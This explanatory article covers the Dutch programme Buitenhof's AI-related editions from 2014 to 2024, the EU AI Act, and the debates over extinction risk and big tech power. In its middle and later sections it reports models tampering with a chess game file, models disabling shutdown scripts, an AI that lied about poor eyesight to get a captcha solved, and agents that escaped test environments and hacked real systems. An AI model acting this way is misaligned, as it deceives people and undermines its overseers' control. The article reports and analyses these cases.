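# Buitenhof's interviews on artificial intelligence, 2023–2024

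## The programme and its 2014 interview on predictions of AI doom

Buitenhof is a Dutch political interview programme that airs on Sundays on NPO 1, the country's main public television channel. It began on 3 September 1995 as the successor to another interview programme, Het Capitool, and is named after a square beside the Binnenhof, the parliamentary complex in The Hague. Three public broadcasters, AVROTROS, BNNVARA and VPRO, produce it. In 2023 and 2024, after ChatGPT had made artificial intelligence (AI) part of everyday politics, Buitenhof was one of the Dutch television programmes where a presenter could question a minister or an expert about it at some length. The programme had already covered predictions of AI doom in an interview in December 2014.

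According to VPRO, Buitenhof airs at ten past twelve, just after the midday news, and is repeated on Monday morning on NPO 2. The programme consists of studio interviews and debates. Most guests have some standing in public life. They include party leaders, ministers, union and employers' representatives, scientists, writers and a fair number of foreign visitors. The presenters take turns. Pieter Jan Hagens presented on 17 December 2023, Twan Huys on 18 February 2024 and Maaike Schoon a week later.

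### What an archived edition can prove

A single Sunday broadcast, or edition, can have a full video on NPO Start (the public broadcasters' streaming service), a podcast, and a web page naming the guests. The guest list often shows only who appeared, and confirming what somebody said requires a recording.

For the edition of 17 December 2023, VPRO's *Buitenhof Podcast* (2023) lists the party leader Frans Timmermans, the psychiatrist Dirk de Wachter, the psychoanalyst Paul Verhaeghe and the photographer Ilvy Njiokiktjien, but gives no subjects. The list therefore does not show whether they discussed the AI Act, the European Union's law on artificial intelligence, although negotiators in Brussels had agreed on it just over a week before and Timmermans had been a European Commissioner until that summer. For 25 February 2024, VPRO's *Buitenhof Podcast* (2024) lists the foreign minister Hanke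 Bruins Slot, the journalist Simon Shuster, the historian Rutger Bregman and the photographer Cigdem Yuksel, again without subjects.

Some entries give more detail than others. The political journalist Tom-Jan Meeus was a guest on 18 February 2024, and VPRO's podcast page for that edition (2024) gives only his name and profession. VPRO's page for 31 March (2024) also gives the question he had come to discuss, which was whether the plain speaking of politicians such as Geert Wilders damages democracy. By March 2025, VPRO (2025) was listing guests with their topics in its note on an edition. The note records that Jet Bussemaker and Caspar van den Berg discussed pressure on academic freedom, but not which side either of them took. Guests' employers sometimes provide that information. Utrecht University's *Buitenhof* (2025), an entry in the university's register of media appearances, dates an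 interview with the historian Beatrice de Graaf and summarises her argument.

VPRO's online overview of editions starts in 2018, so it does not include the 2014 interview. What is known of the conversation comes from a viewer.

### Hawking's warning and De Mul's answer

The interview was about what researchers now call existential risk from AI, the risk that AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over the future. This differs in kind from the harm that systems already in use can do. When a self-driving car misreads a junction or a trading program loses a pension fund's money, people can find the fault, compensate the victims and change the design. After an existential catastrophe, nobody could correct anything. The physicist Stephen Hawking and several co-authors had made a similar distinction in a May 2014 article, which the news agency UPI reported under the headline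 *Stephen Hawking* (2014). They wrote that the effect of AI depends in the short term on who controls it and in the long term on whether anyone can control it.

Hawking's best-known statement came on 2 December 2014, when a BBC interviewer asked about his new Intel speech system, which used a simple form of AI to predict his next word. According to the BBC's *Stephen Hawking warns artificial intelligence could end mankind*, Hawking called such primitive forms very useful, but added that full artificial intelligence "could spell the end of the human race". He argued that a machine that matched human ability could redesign itself, with each version better at redesigning than the last, and that people, who evolve slowly, could not keep up. The BBC also reported the milder view of Rollo Carpenter, who had built the chatbot Cleverbot. Carpenter expected humans to stay in charge for a good while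 and expected a good outcome, but conceded that a machine cleverer than people might help us, ignore us or conceivably destroy us. On 6 December, Ingham and Mollard (2014), in *Artificial intelligence*, reported for AFP that Hawking had brought the pessimistic view of AI back into the news.

The next day Buitenhof put the question to Jos de Mul. De Mul, born in 1956, is now emeritus professor of philosophical anthropology, the study of what sort of being a human is, at Erasmus University Rotterdam, according to his publisher Boom's page *Jos de Mul*. He was a natural choice because he had written that year's essay for the Dutch Month of Philosophy, *Kunstmatig van nature* ("Artificial by nature"), and had debated robot ethics in public in Amsterdam in April. The university's register lists the debate as De Mul's *Ethische robotica* (2014).

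The written account of the interview is *Dutch National TV*, an unsigned, three-sentence blog post of 8 December from REINS (Responsible Intelligent Systems), a research project at Utrecht University led by the philosopher Jan Broersen. In the blogger's paraphrase, De Mul discussed the doomsday predictions of "people like" Hawking and held that people can worry about our growing dependence on AI without accepting the doomsday picture, a view the blogger shared. The next sentence warns of the danger of handing responsibilities to machines even when they are far less intelligent than people. It has no attribution, so the warning may be De Mul's or the blogger's own comment.

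There is some reason to suspect that the blog post adds a gloss. Four years earlier, in *Moral Machines* (2010), De Mul had examined the same delegation to machines and was less worried. He distinguished three stages: designers build values into an object, people then leave it to machines to find the means to a moral end, and finally they leave the ends to machines as well. He concluded that such outsourcing need not undermine our moral autonomy and might even enhance it. Autonomy here means governing oneself, which takes both the mental capacities to do so (memory, planning, self-control) and values that are really one's own. A device that reminds a forgetful patient to take medicine supports those capacities, while one that makes every decision for the patient may erode them. De Mul thus saw delegation as dangerous in some forms and helpful in others, whereas the blog post mentions only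 the danger.

His 2014 essay is darker and stranger. Delft University of Technology's newspaper Delta printed an extract, written as if in 2024, in which social robots accompany released sex offenders, track their movements and moods around the clock, and alert the police when therapy fails. The offenders grow fond of the robots. Then a gang hacks a riot-control robot and uses it in a bank robbery in which three people die, and a malfunctioning robot abuses small children. People have given machines work that friends, guards and therapists used to do, and the harm comes from hacking, faults and commercial manipulation. No superior intellect seizes power in the extract, which fits rather well with the position the blogger heard on television.

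Delta also printed a reply by the Delft roboticist Pieter Jonker, who argued that De Mul was wrong to assume robots that follow a program, because a programmed robot can never cope with situations nobody foresaw. Jonker said the robots of the future would learn, and the real problem would be whoever taught them, since a badly taught robot might steal or pick up extremist sympathies. He was too cautious about some dates (he put a properly functioning cognitive robot ten to twenty years off, and problem robots a century away), but he foresaw more than De Mul on the central point. The chatbots of the real 2024 had learned their behaviour from huge amounts of text and from human feedback, and their makers could not look up in a program why a chatbot had given a particular answer.

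### How far the argument from dependence reaches

The blogger's version can stand as an argument in its own right. People give machines tasks that carry responsibility, and REINS's *Responsible Intelligent Systems* lists examples in medicine, weapons, cars, automated trading, pacemakers and surveillance. A machine cannot answer for what it does, and the people around it lose track of their own liability because each of them did only a small part or trusted the device to do the rest. The argument does not require the machine to be clever. The Dutch science journalist Bennie Mols made a similar case against the talk of an AI threat to humanity a few months after the broadcast. Mols (2015) pointed to a Loganair flight of December 2014 on which the autopilot, which had no real intelligence, put a Scottish aircraft in danger. After lightning struck the plane, the pilots were pulling against the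 autopilot because they believed it had switched itself off.

This is a sound case for worrying about dependence now, since it rests on things anyone can observe and needs no forecast about future machines. But it cannot show that loss of control is unlikely. The fact that simple machines are dangerous in one way is no evidence about whether much more capable machines would be dangerous in another, just as the toll of road accidents is no evidence about nuclear war. The blog post argued only that there is reason for concern even without the doomsday picture.

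The REINS team as a whole went further, declaring in its final report to its European funders, CORDIS's *Final Report Summary*, that warnings of an AI takeover "have no ground". The team thought the danger lay in overestimating AI, because people who overrate a machine will give it responsibilities it cannot handle. It had worked on two remedies. One was a set of formal logics for stating which agent brought about which outcome, so that blame could be traced back to a system's designers. The other was a way of giving machines moral rules whose weights shift with social feedback. The team said the first remedy presupposed AI built from explicit symbols, and it left the programming to later work. Most of the systems that spread after 2022 are not built that way, which makes the worry about lost responsibility more pressing and the first remedy harder to apply.

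REINS's blog post *The fantasies around “basic AI drives”* (2018) gives a reason for thinking that the takeover warnings have no ground. It disputes the American computer scientist Stephen Omohundro's argument that a system with almost any goal will tend to gather resources and remove obstacles, because doing so helps with almost any goal. On Omohundro's account, even a chess program would be dangerous if it were capable enough. The blogger answered that a chess program looks for good moves within a search space, the set of possibilities that its designers have laid down, and that its goal has no meaning outside that space. On this view, the program never considers stealing computing power, because that is not among the possibilities it searches. The blogger granted that if designers widen the space to include actions in the outside world, we should expect the program to find exactly the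 tactics that Omohundro feared, and that anyone who teaches chess to an armed drone should not be surprised when it shoots its opponent.

Those who take existential risk seriously can accept nearly all of this. Their argument does not need a machine with feelings or malice. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, one of its main proponents, warns against reading human motives into machines and sees no reason to expect human-like drives in them. Hawking spoke in 2015 of making sure that computers have "goals aligned with ours", a remark collected in Manchester University's *Worries Hawking*. The worry is that a capable system with a harmless goal and plenty of room to act will resist being switched off, because it cannot achieve its goal while off. Philosophers call this instrumental convergence. HumanProgress' *Why HAL 9000 Was Afraid to Die and Real AIs Aren't* replies that developers breed AI much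 as farmers bred dogs, keeping the obedient systems and discarding the rest.

Two experiments from 2025 bear on this exchange, both by Palisade Research, an American group that studies how AI systems might escape control. In *Demonstrating Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Bondarenko and colleagues gave language models access to a computer and told them to beat a very strong chess engine. Without any hint that they should, some of the newer models tried to tamper with the game instead, for instance by rewriting the file that stored the position of the pieces. These models were close to Omohundro's chess player because they had the wider search space that the 2018 post had allowed for. In *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models*, Schlatter and colleagues gave models simple mathematics problems and warned them partway through that the machine would shut down. Several models sometimes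 disabled the shutdown script, even when explicitly told to let it run.

Neither result shows that a catastrophe is likely. The researchers had created the openings that the models used, and in the second experiment the rate of resistance varied greatly with the wording of the instructions. The results are still evidence against the claim that such behaviour is impossible by definition, and they suggest that breeding for obedience has so far only partly worked.

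The contrast on television also tended to hide a connection between the two worries. People give a system room to act by giving it tasks, and once a hospital or a bank can no longer work without it, switching it off becomes disruptive. Dependence is therefore one way people could lose control. A threat to humanity also does not require superior intelligence. *Fear artificial stupidity, not artificial intelligence*, an AI expert's reply to Hawking, rejected the idea of machines ruling over people but still allowed that machines well short of human ability, such as autonomous weapons, could endanger humanity.

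De Mul himself seems to have moved some way towards this. In an undated interview from about 2018, Erasmus University Rotterdam reported his view that self-replicating robots could take over while remaining inferior to people. He thought people were right to fear autonomous robots but that it was too early to fear superior ones, because robots still had trouble with stairs and faces and nobody had simulated even the nervous system of a roundworm. The point about faces was already out of date. If superintelligence came at all, he expected it to grow out of a merger of human and artificial intelligence, a "swarm mind". He had lectured on this idea in Bilthoven eight days after the Buitenhof broadcast, under the title *De zwermgeest* (2014). He was chiefly troubled that companies like Google and Facebook were using this merger to earn more money and sell people things they do not need.

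## 2023: warnings about AI and the agreement on the EU AI Act

De Mul told viewers in 2014 that they could worry about dependence on machines without believing in a machine takeover. In 2023 the relation between those two worries became a dispute in Dutch politics. Parliament debated chatbots in March, scientists and company heads warned of human extinction in May, and the European Union agreed on the AI Act in December. VPRO's podcast pages for the Sundays nearest to the March debate and the December agreement describe no interview on AI. They also don't mention several plausible guests: the computer scientists Stuart Russell, Yoshua Bengio and Max Welling, the physicist Max Tegmark, the Dutch state secretary for digitalisation Alexandra van Huffelen, and Kim van Sparrentak, who negotiated on the AI Act for the Greens in the European Parliament. The pages cover only some of the year's editions,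 so Buitenhof may have held such an interview on another Sunday.

### The spring editions and the motion on AI's harms

Dutch public television had covered the risk of human extinction from AI by March 2023, though on a programme other than Buitenhof. *Datapoint median 10 AI x risk mentioned on Dutch public TV* (2023), a post on the internet forum LessWrong, describes a talk show of Thursday 23 March on which a science communicator cited a study of AI researchers. The poster thought the intended claim was that half of them saw a 10% probability of AI ending humanity, but the claim made on air was that 10% of half the researchers believed it would. The version on air would mean that one in twenty researchers were convinced of extinction, whereas the intended claim was about how likely a typical researcher thought it was.

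On 28 March the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of the Dutch parliament, held a short debate on AI. According to the official record, *Kunstmatige intelligentie*, Queeny Rajkowski of the governing liberal party VVD had asked for the debate partly to discuss AI's benefits, such as relief for labour shortages, but recent news had alarmed her. Chatbots had told users they wanted to be human, and that morning's Telegraaf carried a story about a Belgian who had killed himself, reportedly after a chatbot persuaded him to. Her motion asked the cabinet to list the harm AI could do to Dutch society, find out what organisations were doing to reduce the risks before the AI Act applied, and report by the summer.

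Van Weerdenburg of Geert Wilders's party PVV objected that such chatbots had probably just followed their users' prompts, and that nobody should pretend AI could already think for itself. Rajkowski replied that the prompt should not matter, because a chatbot asked for a discriminatory algorithm ought to refuse. The economy minister, Micky Adriaansens, shared Rajkowski's concerns and left the motion to the house's judgement, which is how Dutch ministers signal that they find a motion acceptable. She did the same for a request from the progressive liberal party D66 for a government vision on generative AI, but advised against the PVV's proposal for an AI coordination centre. Nobody in the debate mentioned the possibility that AI could cause human extinction.

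The following Sunday, the historian Yuval Noah Harari appeared on Buitenhof to discuss what VPRO describes as the threat to Israeli democracy, alongside Naomi Mestrum, director of a Dutch centre for information on Israel. Harari was also warning about AI at the time. He wrote in The Economist that spring that AI systems can make new AI systems, whereas nuclear weapons cannot build more nuclear weapons. The line reappears in *Losgeslagen superintelligentie* ("Runaway superintelligence"), an article for the weekly De Groene Amsterdammer (van Heezik, 2023).

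The table lists the editions around the year's main events. VPRO's pages for the spring each describe a single conversation, while its pages from October onwards list all the guests but no subjects. The source for 5 March is *Vier dames, een heer en een kooivechter* (Bomhoff, 2023), a viewer's complaint about the manners of politicians in a fifty-minute election debate.

| Edition | Presenter | Guests, with the subject where known | Source |
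|---|---|---|---|
| 26 February | Maaike Schoon | René Paas on gas extraction in Groningen | VPRO |
| 5 March | not known | Six party politicians on the provincial elections | Bomhoff |
| 26 March | Maaike Schoon | Esther Ouwehand and Jaap Smit on nitrogen policy | VPRO |
| 2 April | Pieter Jan Hagens | Yuval Noah Harari and Naomi Mestrum on Israeli democracy | VPRO |
| 9 April | Twan Huys | Pjotr Sauer on Evan Gershkovich, the reporter jailed in Russia | VPRO |
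| 22 October | Pieter Jan Hagens | Onno Eichelsheim, Kim Ghattas, Jonathan Holslag, Ahmet Polat, Hannah Prins, Jantijn Anema | VPRO |
| 3 December | Maaike Schoon | Wopke Hoekstra, Wim Voermans, Lamyae Aharouay, Damiaan Denys, Cigdem Yuksel | VPRO |
| 10 December | Twan Huys | Jaap de Hoop Scheffer, Robert Serry, Tuur Elzinga, Lamyae Aharouay, Yascha Mounk | VPRO |
| 17 December | Pieter Jan Hagens | Frans Timmermans, Dirk de Wachter, Paul Verhaeghe, Ilvy Njiokiktjien | VPRO |

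### The extinction statement and the Dutch dispute

The one-sentence statement of 30 May said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Bill Gates, OpenAI head Sam Altman and Bengio, who had won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science. The statement was easy to sign and hard to test because it did not explain how AI could cause extinction, estimate the probability or propose a policy.

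Bengio gave reasons elsewhere. He told the Belgian journalist Deckmyn (2023), in *Ik heb de gevaren van AI niet ernstig genoeg genomen* ("I did not take the dangers of AI seriously enough"), that AI systems might be smarter than people within ten years. He had always thought that researchers should try to imitate human intelligence, but now considered this a great mistake. In The New York Times he conceded that the systems of 2023 came nowhere near an existential threat, but he worried that nobody could rule one out a few years later.

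The British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, quoted the statement with approval on 26 October. He promised an AI Safety Institute to study the risks, but said his government would not rush to regulate. On 1 and 2 November he hosted a summit at Bletchley Park, where 28 countries, including the Netherlands, and the European Union signed a declaration that the most capable models could do serious and even catastrophic harm. Trade unions and human rights organisations protested that he had left out the people AI already affected most.

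The Dutch debate on these issues appears to have taken place outside Buitenhof. Van Heezik's article of 30 November contrasts the views of two men. Joep Meindertsma, a software entrepreneur who had founded the campaign group PauseAI, thought that an AI capable of ending humanity might exist within a year. Roel Dobbe, a computer scientist at Delft University of Technology, argued that stories about superintelligence help technology companies avoid regulation by shifting attention from present harms to hypothetical ones. He called the British approach "safety washing". Van Heezik largely sides with Dobbe and traces funding from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn to research institutes, student fellowships and advisers in Washington.

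The two camps had nearly united in June behind a petition asking Dutch politicians to take control of AI. Meindertsma told van Heezik that extinction was more prominent in his first draft, and that he shifted the emphasis to bias, disinformation and privacy because fewer people would otherwise have signed. Well-known columnists signed, but the digital rights group Bits of Freedom and the Amsterdam research institute Waag refused because of the remaining text about extinction.

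Waag's director, the internet pioneer Marleen Stikker, was blunter still in a July interview with the public broadcaster HUMAN, *Het is tijd om van onze techno-angst af te komen* (2023) ("It is time to get over our fear of technology"). Asked whether people should worry that AI will soon lead a life of its own, she answered "Onzin" ("nonsense"). She worried instead about the people in charge. Two years later, she discussed Altman's biography on Dutch radio. According to Waag's *Marleen Stikker talks AI on NPO Radio 1*, the conversation was about the ideology behind AI and what it means for one person to have so much power.

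Meindertsma can be right even if extinction is unlikely, provided that it is probable enough to justify the cost of precautions and that the precautions work. He told van Heezik that, given the stakes, it was enough for the scenarios to be imaginable. That seems a fair reason to fund research, which is cheap, but a weak one for halting an industry, since people can imagine any number of catastrophes. Van Heezik also mentions surveys in which AI developers put the chance of extinction at 10 to 30%. These estimates are the beliefs of informed people, but nobody has a method for checking them.

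Dobbe has to show that talk of extinction displaced regulation. His best evidence is Britain, along with Time magazine's finding that OpenAI had lobbied to keep ChatGPT out of the AI Act's high-risk category while its chief executive discussed AI's dangers with politicians. The European Union is a counterexample, because it agreed on a binding law five weeks after the summit. Even if the companies profited from the warnings, that would not make the warnings false. Van Heezik's account of the money also contains at least one error. It names Elon Musk as one of the founders of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute in 2005, but Bostrom set up the institute within the university.

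Dobbe's stronger argument comes from engineering. Many people who fear superintelligence hope to solve the problem through alignment, which means making a system act in line with human values. Dobbe answered that no one can build safety into an object, whether an atom bomb or even a hammer, because safety depends on how and where people use it. This is a good objection to testing a model in isolation and declaring it safe. The comparison with a hammer fits AI agents less well, because an agent may keep working for hours after its user stops directing it.

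Stikker may well be right if by "a life of its own" she means consciousness or a will, but the argument for existential risk does not depend on either. If she means acting against the wishes of the people in charge, she would have to show that they can always foresee or stop what a system does. The 2025 experiments in which models disabled a shutdown script are evidence against that.

### The weekend of the agreement

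Negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states reached agreement on the AI Act late on Friday 8 December. *Europarlementariër Kim van Sparrentak (GroenLinks)*, in the trade magazine Computable, calls the talks the longest in the EU's history. Buitenhof aired about thirty-six hours later, with a former NATO secretary-general, a former UN envoy, the chairman of the trade union federation FNV, a political reporter and a political scientist as guests. Any of them could have brought up the agreement, and Elzinga, the FNV chairman, had an obvious interest in what AI would do to jobs. On the Sunday before the deal, one guest was Hoekstra, a member of the Commission that had proposed the law, though his portfolio was climate. On the Sunday after it, the former commissioner Timmermans was a guest.

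The three guest lists make a full interview on the AI Act unlikely, because editors who want to spend ten minutes on a new law usually invite someone who knows it. A question or passing remark remains possible. There was also plenty of other news to cover, since Wilders had won the general election on 22 November and parties were still working out who would form a coalition.

It would be unfair to call Buitenhof unusually slow. *Bepaalt journalistieke aandacht voor AI het denken in Nederland?*, an article by the research group Ontwerpen aan de Journalistiek on coverage around ChatGPT's first anniversary, points out that nobody had yet studied which ideas about AI Dutch journalists spread or challenge. The government's scientific advisers had complained of both inflated hopes and exaggerated fears.

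### What the negotiators agreed

The AI Act mostly regulates uses of AI, and sorts them by risk. It bans a few outright, including social scoring, systems that manipulate people into harming themselves, the mass scraping of faces from the internet to build recognition databases, and emotion recognition at work and in schools. Police may use live facial recognition in public only for a few serious purposes. A second tier covers high-risk uses, such as selecting job applicants, marking exams, judging creditworthiness and deciding on asylum claims. Suppliers of these systems must manage risks, document their work, check their data and make human oversight possible. Under a lighter tier, a chatbot's users must know that they are dealing with a machine, and suppliers must mark synthetic images and text. Suppliers of spam filters and most other software have almost no new duties.

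Opinions soon differed on how much AI falls in the second tier. The consultancy KPMG said that nearly all the AI organisations were developing or introducing was high-risk. Van Sparrentak told Computable that the great majority was not, and that most companies had little or nothing to fear. By contrast, the scholars José van Dijck, Natali Helberger and Corien Prins wrote in NRC on 21 December about a proliferation of unregulated AI applications (listed in Utrecht University's *Media contributions*).

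General-purpose AI models are hard to classify by use, because the same model may write poems and screen job applications. The Commission's 2021 proposal had no rules for generative AI. *De Europese AI-verordening* (Meuwese and Wolswinkel, 2024) describes how addressing the lack of such rules and other criticisms made the law steadily more complex, until the familiar risk pyramid no longer covered it. The added rules require every supplier of a general-purpose model to keep technical documentation, inform the companies that build on the model, respect copyright and publish a summary of the training data. Some exemptions apply to open-source models.

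The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which the law presumes once training has taken more than 10²⁵ calculations. The number of calculations is commonly estimated as six times the model's parameters (its adjustable numbers) times the pieces of text it learned from. GPT-3, the OpenAI model of 2020, had 175 billion parameters and learned from about 300 billion pieces of text, which gives roughly 3 × 10²³ calculations, about a thirtieth of the threshold. Computing power is a crude measure of danger because a better method can produce an equally capable model with less of it. The supplier may therefore contest the presumption, and the Commission may designate models below the threshold. Suppliers of models with systemic risk must test them, including by attacking them, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft.

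This part of the law reflects the concerns of both sides of the Dutch dispute. Its preamble mentions discrimination and disinformation, as well as loss of control and models that copy themselves. Dobbe had feared that worries such as loss of control would crowd out rules about problems such as discrimination.

### From agreement to enforcement

The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, but its obligations apply in stages. Dutch politicians were already referring to it by then. When members of parliament asked about warnings from OpenAI employees, the minister cited the Act's rules on synthetic content as a limit on disinformation, in an answer published by the Tweede Kamer. In questions about the government's new vision on generative AI, GroenLinks-PvdA, the left-wing alliance led by Timmermans, still called the technology too weakly regulated to embrace. The Tweede Kamer (2024) published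 these questions with the replies of 27 June.

The bans have applied since February 2025 and the duties for general-purpose models since August 2025. The high-risk duties were the core of the original proposal and are the part of the law aimed most directly at the harms Dobbe wanted to put first. They were due in August 2026 but have been delayed. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 at the latest, and to August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules.

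Enforcement against the makers of large models began on 2 August 2026. The Commission can now evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine suppliers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, The Next Web reported that month in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...*. Reuters, citing a Bloomberg report of 4 December 2026, said the Commission plans to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as soon as that month. Both companies had disclosed that AI agents got out of test environments and hacked other organisations' systems.

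Meindertsma had told van Heezik that he feared hacking most, since it required no superintelligence, only an AI better than a good hacker at finding weak spots. That warning has held up far better than his suggestion that an AI able to end humanity might exist by late 2024. Dobbe, who wanted engineers to study faults in an AI's surroundings, can point to the same incidents. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic traced four of them to such a fault, a configuration error that had connected the tests to the internet. But the company also blamed its models, which had discounted evidence that the systems they were attacking were real.

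It is uncertain whether the AI Act covers such cases. The Next Web reported in October 2026, in *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports*, that some lawyers argue it does not, because the law exempts research. The exemption covers testing before a model goes on the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. The companies can argue that they meant to run a simulation, but the Commission can point out that their agents broke into real computers.

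## 2024: the power of technology companies over the state

The AI Act can work only if public authorities can inspect AI suppliers and punish them when necessary. During 2024 several Dutch writers argued that governments were losing this power over big tech, the few largest, mostly American, technology companies that supply platforms, cloud computing and AI. Buitenhof came nearest to this subject on 3 March 2024, when Twan Huys interviewed the journalist Huib Modderkolk about his book *Dit wil je écht niet weten* ("You really don't want to know this").

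### The Modderkolk interview and the other editions

Modderkolk writes about hacking and espionage for the newspaper de Volkskrant. The only known account of the conversation is the programme's short description, Buitenhof's *Over de schaduwkanten van de online samenleving* (2024). According to the description, the conversation covered the downsides of online society and the need for governments to think harder about the harm apps and data do to society. The description does not mention AI, any company or any of the book's cases. AI may have come up anyway, because many apps use it to decide what people see, but there is no evidence that Huys asked about it.

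Podcast pages for five other Sundays between January and April 2024 list nobody known mainly for work on AI. On 28 January Huys hosted the president of the Dutch central bank and the commander of the armed forces, according to Buitenhof's *Klaas Knot, Onno Eichelsheim, Natascha van Weezel, Ahmet Polat* (2024). Maaike Schoon's guests on 7 April included a trade minister, the leader of D66 and the head of the airline KLM, according to Buitenhof's *Geoffrey van Leeuwen, Rob Jetten, Marjan Rintel, Ahmet Polat* (2024).

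The guest closest to technology was David van Weel, then the NATO official responsible for innovation and cyber threats, who appeared on 18 February. But he and two other guests, the founder of The Moscow Times and the Kremlin critic Bill Browder, probably talked about Russia, where the opposition leader Alexei Navalny had died two days before. Buitenhof offered videos of that edition with Russian subtitles.

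Marietje Schaake and Reijer Passchier, who made the fullest Dutch case against the power of technology companies, are not on any of the lists, and neither is known to have appeared on Buitenhof in 2024. The lists also omit the software developer Bert Hubert and Yuval Noah Harari, who had been a guest in April 2023. Buitenhof may still have interviewed one of them after 7 April.

### The argument about company power

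In *Former European Parliament member and tech critic talks AI*, Albergotti (2024) introduces Schaake as a former Dutch member of the European Parliament, now at Stanford University, whose book *The Tech Coup* had just come out. She later condensed the book into a paper for the Dutch Senate, *Positie Paper Deskundigenbijeenkomst Big Tech en de Weerbaarheid van de Democratische Rechtsstaat* (Schaake, 2025), which starts from the observation that digitalisation almost always means privatisation. A public body that replaces its own archive or mail server with a digital service usually buys that service from a company. As more public bodies do this, companies take on work that used to belong to states. They set limits on speech, gather intelligence, and build and defend critical infrastructure.

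This gives the companies market power and knowledge that the government doesn't have. Schaake writes that they use intellectual property rights to keep their business models secret, seek approval for data centres under other names, and decide for themselves whether to report how much water and electricity they use. Regulators therefore have to supervise systems they cannot inspect.

Schaake had already discussed AI with the historian Maarten van Rossem in a conversation published in December 2023 as *AI bedreigt de democratie* ("AI threatens democracy") (Willemse, 2023). She said she was not an alarmist, but she did not dismiss the alarmists' claims either. She objected that nobody outside the companies could check them. She wanted a public stock of data and computing power so that independent scientists could build large models and verify what companies said about theirs.

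One of her own examples shows why such checks matter. She told Van Rossem about an AI system that had hired a person online to solve a captcha, the puzzle that websites use to keep out bots, and had pretended to have poor eyesight. In her telling the system did this by itself, but the testers had helped it, a detail that was left out as the story spread.

Her other example, the childcare benefits scandal, fits the argument less well. The Dutch tax authority wrongly accused thousands of parents of fraud, and she blamed this partly on blind trust in algorithms. But the algorithm belonged to the tax authority, and a state that controls its own technology can still conceal how it works and do great harm with it.

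Passchier, a professor at the Open Universiteit who also teaches constitutional law in Leiden, discussed the constitution in his inaugural lecture of 31 May 2024. In *De vloek van Big Tech* ("The curse of big tech"), Passchier (2024) concedes that nothing has changed on paper. States and the EU still make the law, and no constitution gives Microsoft or Google special privileges. But he argues that a constitution also includes who holds power in practice, and that this has shifted.

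Large technology companies spend an estimated €30 million or more a year on lobbying in Brussels alone, and Passchier says their lobbying wholly or partly blocked a ban on profiling and a European digital tax. If strict laws pass anyway, he says, the companies can afford to fight them in court for years. A fine of a few hundred million euros, perhaps seven years after the offence, is a business cost to a company that earns tens of billions a year. The companies can also move, and states compete to attract their offices and data centres. Passchier cites a Volkskrant report that the Dutch tax authority helped Uber keep information from foreign tax authorities.

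Dependence on technology companies makes all of this harder to correct. Passchier's figures come from the public broadcaster NOS, which had examined the cloud use of more than 20,000 Dutch organisations and published the results two days before the Modderkolk interview. Cloud services are storage, software and computing power rented in someone else's data centre. About 60% of the organisations did business with Microsoft, including both houses of parliament. More than half of the municipalities had moved their mail to its servers. Of 110 companies essential to the country, 60% used Microsoft or Google, and every electricity and gas network operator had chosen Microsoft. The ministries still ran their own mail servers.

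Passchier calls the result digital feudalism. He compares the companies' terms of service and software to the separate legal orders that nobles, cities and the Church maintained before the modern state. He also thinks people now hold their tools as vassals held land, on conditions set by somebody else. The buyer of a Tesla or a copy of Windows, for example, does not fully control it. The comparison works in part, particularly for conditional ownership, but a municipality, unlike a serf, can leave by changing suppliers if it is willing to pay. How feudal the relationship is therefore depends on the cost of leaving, which Passchier does not estimate in the lecture.

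He has since used stronger language. Universiteit Leiden's *Big Tech* (2026) reports that he considers big tech an existential threat to the democratic rule of law. He does not mean human extinction, which he had dismissed in the lecture as "a lot of noise". As evidence, he points out that seven technology companies are together worth more on the stock market than the EU produces in a year. The comparison is weak evidence, because share prices reflect all the profits investors expect in the future, while the EU figure covers only one year of production.

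### Services that Europe has not matched, and rules that may backfire

Passchier himself acknowledges much of the case for relying on American suppliers. He grants that European alternatives are few, do less and are often difficult to connect to existing systems. Moving to an American supplier also seems cheaper, at least initially. Even KPN, a Dutch telecoms company that sells cloud services, became a customer. And when the Russian invasion knocked out part of Ukraine's internet, Elon Musk's Starlink immediately gave the army a replacement. On this view, the companies grew large because they are good at what they do, and a hospital that chooses Microsoft is acting in its patients' interests.

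That justifies the hospital's decision better than it justifies the overall result. *Signalen van toenemende afhankelijkheid van big tech* (2025), by the Rathenau Instituut, which advises the Dutch parliament on technology, describes how organisations gradually hand over control of their core processes until companies direct whole public sectors, though no one deliberately chose this. Each organisation weighs its own costs, which don't include the country's loss of alternatives.

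The reply about regulation is harder to answer. Passchier reports that the EU's privacy law, the GDPR, may have hurt smaller companies more than the giants, which can hire as many compliance officers as they need. Newer laws put extra duties on the largest platforms, and some European firms may prefer to stay small enough to avoid them. At a hearing on 26 May 2025, he told senators that Europe should regulate anyway, because without rules it would fail to protect privacy or counter disinformation (Eerste Kamer, *Verslag van een deskundigenbijeenkomst*, 2025). But he thought the rules would work only if the government and vital companies first became less dependent.

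Critics of big tech disagree about how to achieve that. Schaake supports a "Eurostack", a set of European technologies to replace American ones. She rejects the objection that it is too late, because nobody can call an attempt a failure before making it. Passchier warned the senators against creating a European big tech, which would give Europe the same problem in thirty years. He wants procurement rules that favour small companies, and in the lecture he also proposed stricter duties for the owners of technology that society cannot do without. Hubert, in *Van cloud tot crisis*, also advises against pursuing a new European monopolist. He proposes standard, interchangeable parts that many suppliers could offer, like vacuum cleaner bags. *Can Democracy Coexist with Big Tech?*, an episode of the podcast Capitalisn't with Schaake, raises the more basic question of whether it would be so bad if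 innovation suffered but democracy won. Voters might accept that trade for office software, but they would probably be less willing to give up better medical AI.

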